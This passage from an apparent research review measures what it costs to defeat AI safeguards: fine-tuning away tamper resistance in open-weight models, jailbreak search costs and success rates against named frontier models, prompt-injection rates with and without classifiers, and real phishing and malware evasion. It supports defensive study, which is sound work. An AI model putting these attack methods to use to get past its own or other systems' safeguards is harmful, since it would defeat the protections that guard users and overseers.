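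The attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and took 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the main obstacle, since the data and test questions for their experiments cost more than $200,000 to produce. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, but nobody has measured how much data a successful attack would need.

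An attacker can avoid this effort by putting the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt. They argue that a person who can find the text may gain little from giving it to a model. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. In their tests, filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

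Two papers from 2026 explore ways to improve on document filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It suggests that a developer could later teach a filtered model the missing material fairly efficiently for legitimate uses, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. During pretraining on filtered text, a program repeatedly adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. To make the model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of such text as after filtering alone. This is the clearest measured increase among these defences in the amount of training data an attacker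 needs, but the method's own developers measured it, and on a model with only 1 billion weights.

A model that lacks information about a topic at release can still learn it quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by rewriting a model in a form that gives the same answers but responds differently to training. Suppose one model stores a number w directly, while another stores v and calculates w as 100 × v. The factor of 100 enlarges both the gradient for v and the effect of changing v, so one training step moves w 10,000 times as far in the second model. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that contains no information about a topic, by two standard measures, yet recovers the missing ability in a single step. Their result doesn't contradict the delay that O'Brien and colleagues measured,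 but it means the absence of information can't prove that every attack will take as long.

### The value of a delay

Qi and colleagues compare safeguards with burglary-resistant safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That delay is useful if a guard is on the way, but nobody will interrupt an attacker working on a downloaded model. Making the attack harder still protects against people who lack the resources for it, and against those who could get the same help more easily elsewhere.

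As with a reused jailbreak, the effort also falls mostly on the first attacker, because others can download the altered model. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Most public models have only ordinary refusal training, so we can infer little from this number about tamper-resistant ones. An attacker may not need to defeat tamper resistance anyway. Henderson and colleagues note that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available, and the same applies to making one model harder to alter.

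Before release, a developer can also measure how dangerous a model becomes once someone has altered it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes fine-tuning the company's public model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level for biology. This argument for release relies on the model's limited abilities rather than a safeguard, so it would not apply to a more capable model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no developer of another leading public model is known to have reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

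## Measurements of what it costs to break a released system

Researchers who attack an online model with only a customer's access test its training, safety classifiers and account bans together. Most report only how often they succeed within a fixed number of attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues object that this ignores how much computation each attack takes, which can differ by orders of magnitude. A few studies measure the money, expert hours or attempts an attack takes. Because these studies test whole systems, they rarely show how much of the difficulty comes from training.

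### The price of a universal jailbreak

The most detailed cost measurements come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Attackers can combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

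The researchers tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. For each model and area, a combination had to pass three stages:

1. It had to get harmful help with at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It had to do the same with at least 12 of 24 new ones.
3. On all 72 requests, it had to succeed at least 54 times, or 75%. It then counted as a universal jailbreak.

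| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimate) |

A language model scored the answers. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes, so the true numbers are probably higher. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

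The $58 and $278 are query fees divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The whole random search against Grok cost about $3,700. The two figures exclude labour and the work of building the search program, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that they are not market prices. A skilled attacker would need far fewer tries. Of the expert's combinations, 77% worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones.

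### Paying for a single jailbreak

An average over 63 jailbreaks can mislead, because many may be near copies of one idea and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before finding the first reliable jailbreak:

cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near copies

This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and continues to 103 only if at least half succeed. Reliably distinguishing a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% takes 103 requests. Suppose a request costs 10 cents, one candidate in ten passes the short test, and one in fifty is universal. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate, or 875 per success, which costs $87.50. If near copies make the search 1.5 times as long, the cost is about $131.

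By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. Neither model had one in biology. The estimates depend heavily on the method. For cyberattacks with Grok, dividing the fees by the number of jailbreaks gives $24, compared with $206 by this method. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under all the settings the researchers chose.

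No candidate succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could not calculate a cost per success directly. They instead estimated a minimum using the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. If an average of 3 in 1,000 random candidates were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 candidates would all fail only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 3 in 1,000, and that an attacker would have to try more than 333 candidates on average. Putting this limit into the cost formula gave a minimum of $14,200. The true cost is infinite if none of the possible combinations works.

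The $14,200 minimum looks too high for a careful attacker. Timm and colleagues give the same minimum with and without the short test, although that test cuts their estimate for chemical weapons with Gemini from $3,300 to $307. If nearly every candidate fails the short test, the attacker makes about 8 requests per candidate instead of 103, and the formula gives roughly $1,100. The minimum is also the same for every model and area without a universal jailbreak, even though requests to the models are priced differently. The ranking of the four models is therefore better supported than the claim that the costs of breaking them differ more than a hundredfold.

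The search also left out attacks that adapt to the model's refusals. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Adaptive attacks take more queries, but they may be the only ones that work on the strongest systems.

### Reusing a jailbreak

A jailbreak that costs $278 to find costs 28 cents a use if an attacker reuses it a thousand times. It may fail on up to a quarter of requests, so each successful answer costs up to 37 cents, plus the fee for the query. A $14,200 jailbreak reused as many times would cost $14.20 a use.

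The $278 jailbreak costs $13.90 a use if the developer blocks it after 20 uses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Reuse also matters less for some of the gravest harms, because someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon may need only a few answers, which leaves few uses to spread the cost of the search over.

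### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of this testing. The time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The specialists still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

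Seven hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour would cost $700, more than the query fees for a universal jailbreak against Gemini. Counting only the fees can therefore leave out most of the cost of an attack that needs skilled people. These specialists find jailbreaks for a living, so a beginner might take much longer or never succeed.

HEAL Security relays Anthropic's statement that outside testers competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours on its model Claude Fable 5 before release without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that would mean an average of more than 330 hours per universal jailbreak, but only if every hour had the same chance of success. Testers who try similar ideas learn less from each extra hour. Within days of the release, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced a way past the safeguards that used several AI agents working together.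 This doesn't refute Anthropic's statement, since a bypass need not be universal, but it shows that a new approach can appear quickly.

### Success by number of attempts

Anthropic publishes attack success rates by number of attempts in its system cards, which report tests of new models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had collected from thousands of expert attackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the card's success rates as 4.7% within 1 attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100.

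If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 38% within ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some of the attacker's goals are much harder to reach than others. If each attempt instead had a 7.5% chance on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63% for one, ten and a hundred attempts, almost exactly as reported. An attacker with one of the easier goals would then need about 13 attempts on average, while one with a harder goal could fail a hundred times.

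Three numbers are too few to prove that this explanation is right. The harder goals might be reached after a thousand attempts, or by a kind of attack missing from the collection. The attacks may also resemble one another, so that one failure makes the next more likely. In any of these cases, extrapolating from the success rate of a single attempt would overstate how much an attacker gains by repeating the same methods, though an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

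Anthropic has since stopped using this test because its models had come close to a perfect score. Its replacement counts only prompt injections and stops at 15 attempts, so the results aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported these in September 2026, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
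| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

If attempts were independent, the success rate after 15 attempts would be about 5.8% for Opus 5 and 8.6% for Fable 5, so the gap is again in the same direction but much smaller. For Fable 5.1, only five of 7,124 runs succeeded, which is too few to tell whether there is a gap. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with a success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

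Such a score also depends on how up to date the attacks are. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Some requests in the September test went to an older model, but the added attacks and scenarios are the more likely reason for most of the rise.

### Automated attacks on three Claude models

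In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Claude models through their ordinary online interface. The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests of 55 kinds, from insults and copyright infringement to malware. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful.

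Two attacks were tested on all three models. In the tree search, an attacking model rewrites a request in several ways, builds on the most promising versions and repeats this up to three times. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewords the request once, without feedback. Some attempts got no answer, so the table also gives success rates for answered attempts only.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
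| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Share of attempts answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in the tree search almost disappears when unanswered attempts are excluded. Franco concludes that the advantage came mostly from Fable 5 declining to reply more often, rather than resisting better when it did reply. The comparison is imperfect because the models answered different sets of requests. An empty answer may also come from a separate classifier rather than the model. Under persuasion, the difference remains large whether or not unanswered attempts are counted, so the model itself probably resists better there.

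Just over half of the tree search's successes against each of the two Fable models came at its first step. Franco gives no price per jailbreak, but abandoned a third kind of attack on Fable 5.1 because it cost too much. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into parts, succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts against each of the two older models.

Fable 5.1 resisted both attacks less well than its predecessor, so a newer model isn't always harder to break. But Franco used a newer attacking model against it, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5, because most of Franco's requests concerned lesser harms and getting one request answered is far easier than finding a universal jailbreak. On cybersecurity requests, the tree search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6% of the time.

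### Which layer stopped the attack

FAR.AI's data suggest that classifiers prevented universal jailbreaks in biology, the only area in which neither Gemini nor Grok had one. Timm and colleagues also sent their harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked them before the model produced anything. Gemini's service blocked 97% or more of the biological requests and less than 3% of those in any other area. Grok's blocked over 80% in biology, at most 39% in chemistry and hardly any elsewhere. However, the developers may also have trained the models more carefully on biology.

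Claude Fable 5's service blocked every one of these requests in all five areas, so its clean record is almost no evidence about the model's own training. GPT-5.6 Sol's chemistry results are more informative. Its service blocked less than 3% of the chemical requests in advance, yet the model gave no harmful answers to them and had no universal jailbreak in chemistry. Either the model's training or a filter on its reasoning or answers must have stopped the remaining attacks.

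Anthropic's tests with and without added safeguards separate the layers more directly. In its July 2026 card, the company describes prompt injections by professional attackers against models using a web browser, across 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The added safeguards, called auto mode, are a classifier that inspects what the model reads and another that blocks dangerous actions.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeed without added safeguards | With auto mode |
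| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0% |

The middle column shows how well the frozen models resist attacks by themselves, and its values differ more than thirtyfold. As with the three models that Le and colleagues attacked, these models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to any one kind of training. To isolate the effect of training against attacks, we would need to compare two versions of one model, as in the comparison of Meta SecAlign with the Llama model it was built from.

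With auto mode, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, so most of that model's protection came from the classifiers. They may protect it less well against attackers who prepare for them. In the September card, Anthropic explains that it took the attacks in its browser test from work on an older model, Opus 4.7, and applied them to newer ones. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody had tuned them to get past auto mode.

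The quality of the safeguards added around a model also matters. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. An attacker who keeps trying can still get past safeguards. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, prompt injections succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

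A defense layer built for one threat can weaken the system against another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but classifiers pass some of Fable 5's requests about cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8. In the July card, which tested without this switch, prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5. In September, with the switch active, they succeeded in 9.7% of attempts against Fable 5. In July, 7% of attempts had succeeded against Opus 4.8, so the switch to a weaker model probably explains much of the increase. Sonnet 5's rate in the same test stayed at 0.3%, which makes a stronger attack a less likely cause. On Gray Swan's separate collection of prompt injections, passing requests to Opus 4.8 did no measurable harm.

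## Field records and surveys of attacks on systems in use

Attackers in experiments and paid tests follow researchers' rules, but spammers, fraudsters and malware writers choose their own methods, and records of their attacks suggest that they mostly choose simple ones. Robust training, as researchers usually test it, prepares models for attacks that few criminals seem to use.

### Attackers who can change anything

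In the standard experiment on image classifiers, the attacker receives a photograph and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this rule in well over fifty papers on defences. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and could not find a convincing one. Real attackers have other constraints:

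- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a film of a television screen.
- A spammer has to deliver the advert, but can design the email or image from scratch.
- A malware writer needs a program that still does its damage, but can rewrite everything else.
- A person whom a face-recognition system would turn away needs a disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious, but it can look like anybody.
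- A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

Even where a tiny change would fool a model, an easier attack may work better. Researchers have often justified their defences with the example of an attacker subtly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works in any light. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway.

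This is a strong objection to treating robust accuracy at 8/255 as a measure of security, but a weaker one to robust training itself, because a developer can train on larger changes if a program can generate them.

### Phishing pages and emails that got past filters

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector, which checks images of web pages for signs such as a copied logo. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples.

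The tricks on these pages were simple, and some pages used several. The phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo on 20 and left the name out on 16. None of these tricks requires a gradient, though Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attackers could say for certain how they made the pages. The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would leave out well-made adversarial examples, which the detector would misclassify with high confidence.

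*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection systems, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it and so adds no new evidence. Attackers can also search for weaknesses without gradients. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best.

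Such a search needs many queries, which a working system may not allow. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against spam on Facebook. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content of a post. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, so a failed attempt reveals much less than it would in Lowd and Meek's experiments on spam filters.

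Query counts can also misrepresent the work involved. In a 2021 contest, people tried to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them, and four teams succeeded with every page. The winning pair used 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see how others did, so the dates don't measure working hours either.

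More recent phishers often keep the detector from seeing the harmful page. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied emails that passed every filter at five companies between January and October 2024. Employees reported the emails, and experts confirmed 5,181 as malicious. Of these, 1,551 led to a working page with a fake login form.

Of 1,267 emails that aimed to steal passwords, 943 led to pages protected by Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that websites use to keep out bots. A security scanner that fails Turnstile's test never reaches the fake login form. Another 35 emails contained faulty QR codes that phones could read but two of three leading email filters could not. Adversarial training wouldn't help a classifier against either trick, because the classifier never receives the page or link it should classify.

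Boulila and colleagues also found changes similar to the tiny ones studied in laboratories. Pages linked from 103 emails shifted all their colours slightly, perhaps to confuse tools that compare a page's appearance with that of the genuine page. The shift was the same on every page, so the phishers did not need to compute it separately for each one.

### An adversarially trained detector on live data

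Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues tested adversarial training on real malware in *One Detector Fits All* (2025). Their detector identifies malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where attackers upload code that steals passwords or installs other malware. A program generated attacks for training by rewriting known malicious packages so that they still worked, and keeping the changes that most reduced how malicious the detector rated them.

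On a standard collection, the ordinary detector caught 95% of malicious packages before this rewriting and 24% after it. The adversarially trained detector caught 87% of the rewritten packages, even though the program had optimised new attacks against it. Both detectors were set to flag 1% of harmless packages by mistake.

The gain was far smaller on live data. Among 122,398 releases uploaded over 80 days in late 2024, the ordinary detector found 242 of 354 malicious ones and the adversarially trained detector found 246. Even this gain is doubtful, because the researchers tried ten different amounts of adversarial training data on these same uploads and chose the best. Detectors trained with the other nine amounts all did worse than the ordinary detector.

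A second test, on 91,949 releases from spring 2025, avoids this problem. The researchers also tried adding the 2024 uploads to the training data.

| Training | Malicious releases found, out of 216 | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 147 | 798 |
| Adversarial | 153 | 792 |
| Ordinary, with 2024 uploads | 167 | 786 |
| Adversarial, with 2024 uploads | 180 | 781 |

Newer data helped more than adversarial training did, and using both helped most. This is some of the best field evidence that training on attacks can improve a detector, and it also shows that retraining helps.

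The gain was small partly because few attackers used the disguises the detector had trained on. Only 26% of the malicious releases that either detector found in late 2024 showed any of these disguises. The attackers also had no chance to study the new detector, so the test can't measure how much harder it would be to evade on purpose.

False alarms limit what a detector can do in practice. PyPI dropped an earlier malware scanner after two years because it raised too many, and PyPI's maintainers have only about 20 minutes a week to check alarms. With a stricter setting to fit that time, the best detector found 92 of the 216 malicious releases and raised 81 false alarms in 37 days.

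Montaruli and colleagues ran these tests themselves and reported the malware to PyPI. Using a looser setting, they also checked 1,596 releases of packages that a multinational software company uses and got 46 false alarms. None of these releases was malicious, so the trial shows only that the company could handle checking that many alarms, not that the detector would have protected it.

### What practitioners said in surveys

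In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and others asked 28 companies in 11 industries for their views on adversarial machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most participants did not know how to respond and worried mainly about poisoning. Raff, Benaroch and Farris report in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

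In a survey released in 2022 and published in 2023, Kathrin Grosse and others asked more than a hundred practitioners about countermeasures. Apruzzese and colleagues sum up the general answer as "Why do so?" In a separate 2021 study, many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models.

Some practitioners had considered adversarial examples and decided that other threats mattered more. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern takes more effort than calculating an adversarial example. He added that many simpler attacks already got through, and asked why the company should prioritise this one.

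Berlin's reasoning is better evidence than the general lack of concern, because people who have never considered an attack are unlikely to notice one. The surveys predate the widespread use of language models in business, so they provide little evidence of how companies now view jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### The case against robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust models, because attacks on their models are unlikely or because other measures are better value. They start from a calculation like that of Samsinger and colleagues. If all errors cost the same, robust training is worthwhile only when

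accuracy lost < ordinary accuracy × share of inputs attacked

If a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of its inputs are attacks, making it robust is worthwhile only if this lowers its accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. Few robust models meet this standard. The formula also overstates the acceptable loss, because it assumes that attacks do not lower a robust model's accuracy at all.

Robust training is worthwhile at a lower rate of attack if errors under attack do more harm, as in Samsinger and colleagues' model. In Raff and colleagues' example, a lender can often recover money from an honest borrower it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

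Raff and colleagues also count the computation needed for robust training, but their estimate looks too high. They write that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, while Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times. For a model that costs $1,000 to train ordinarily, robust training would add at least $99,000 by the first estimate and at most $29,000 by the second.

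Their argument for other measures is more persuasive. A company can require a credit card before someone uses the model, check a random sample of its decisions, or retrain it every few months so that old attacks stop working. In one of their eight case studies, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check at a Chinese tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key, which would have been a more certain remedy than a more robust face-recognition model.

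Researchers took apart an antivirus program made by Cylance and found strings of text that made it accept malicious files, much as innocent words once got spam past filters. Because anyone could buy a copy and study it, Raff and colleagues consider robust training one of the few workable remedies in this case.

They allow further exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer attackers a large reward, and for companies that supply models for customers to build into their own products. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option as companies improve the rest of their security, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

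The main weakness of the case is that its likelihoods are the researchers' own judgments. For example, they put the chance of a white-box attack near zero for a typical company, because an attacker who could steal the model would probably have easier ways to do harm. That is plausible for a bank's private fraud detector, but not for a model anyone can download.

### A jailbreak that outlived its model

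In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model with public weights, for FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused all their direct requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Without any changes, it had a 100% success rate on the new model.

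They estimate that an attacker can reuse this jailbreak in about 15 minutes. Two other attacks, which they estimate take 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. All three worked through DeepSeek's own online service.

Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge that defeats one filter is still useful after retraining. In this case it was, so attackers did not have to search again when a new model was released. Some old attacks transfer less well. The prewritten prompts that Le and colleagues used succeeded only 25.6% of the time against the related model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

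The result is weak evidence about adversarial training, because DeepSeek may never have trained the model against this jailbreak. The company's earlier models had also been easy to break. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and all 50 worked. DeepSeek could still block the public jailbreak on its own service, but not in downloaded copies.

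### Attacks that nobody recorded

The FAR.AI test shows what an attacker could do with a public jailbreak, but not how many people have used it to cause harm. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks may have been rare, or victims may seldom have recognised or reported them.

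The phishing data have a similar gap, because they omit emails that got past the filter and fooled the reader. The five companies' filters let through about 50 million emails a month. Employees reported about 14,000 of these, and experts judged roughly 500 of the reported emails to be malicious. The count of 216 malicious releases on PyPI also includes only those that appeared in public databases or that a detector flagged and the researchers confirmed. The best detector found 180 of the 216, or 83%, but its true detection rate was lower if other malicious releases went unnoticed.

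None of these studies of phishing and malware measured what the victims lost. A company may not know that a model's mistake led to a theft, and if it does, it has little reason to say so publicly. The calculation by Raff and colleagues depends heavily on the cost of an error under attack, so a company that relies on public records may underestimate the value of a robust model.

The attackers in these records were also responding to the defences of the time. A phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to learn gradient-based attacks, but might if robust training made blurring useless. Phishers already adapt to other defences, such as email filters that treat new web addresses as suspicious. A 2009 study found that criminals sent most of their spam around the time the phishing site appeared, but in the 2024 emails, the typical phisher had registered the address about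 24 days in advance.

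## Cases of defences repaired after release

Defenders can adapt too. A developer who hosts a model can retrain it, put a new classifier in front of it or switch it off, and every customer gets the change at once. Goodfellow wanted models that change all the time. Developers' repairs so far have been less ambitious. Somebody finds an attack, and the developer then trains something to stop it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

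Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, a counterpart with fewer safeguards, at the same time, but only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In launch week, Understanding AI wrote in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

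On June 12, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on both models. Ma (2026) reported in *'It's not a jailbreak'* that the order barred Anthropic from giving access to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and misuse them. The fear had some basis, since Anthropic itself considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but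 the most skilled people, and Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same demonstration. The company said the bypass fell within the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read the findings and told Ma's readers, through a public post, that the bypass was not a jailbreak and that the prompts sought help defenders need.

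Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the Amazon researchers obtained nothing new, but weaker evidence about what a hostile user could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to play down the bypass. The government's side is harder to assess because the Commerce Department did not answer Ma's request for comment.

Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier to recognise the reported behaviour, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

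Anthropic made this repair in a separate classifier and announced no change to Fable 5's own weights. A hosted system can therefore improve while the main model stays frozen. The 99% covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it. FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but nobody ran the same search before the repair. The 18 days between the order and its withdrawal included talks with the government, so they do not measure how long the repair took. Neither customers nor attackers could use Fable 5 during those days, whereas attackers can still use a model that its developer keeps running during a repair.

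A second repair made a defence less restrictive. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for other work while the company refined the classifier. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology questions now cause the system to switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. The company checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but published no attack success rates from before and after the change.

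### Learning from one observed attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a developer can learn from a single jailbreak. Their best method has four steps:

1. Somebody spots a jailbreak that worked.
2. A language model summarises its strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack.
3. A program fine-tunes a classifier that screens incoming requests, using these jailbreaks and a supply of ordinary requests.
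4. The developer resets the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was.

The researchers tried six kinds of jailbreak on three language models. After the classifier learned from one example of each kind, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new jailbreaks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions, such as a request in a different cipher. Blocking requests that match certain text patterns, which uses less compute, also worked well on the original kinds but much worse on altered ones.

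When training only repeated the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests. With 1,000 generated jailbreaks of each kind, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the classifier had trained on ordinary requests from the same collection they used to test it.

This is strong evidence that a classifier can generalise from one attack to close variants of it. It is weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform against attackers who respond to the repair, because the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance and nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained classifier. Fixed attacks of this kind made Meta SecAlign look secure until Nasr and colleagues attacked it adaptively. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response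 system works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

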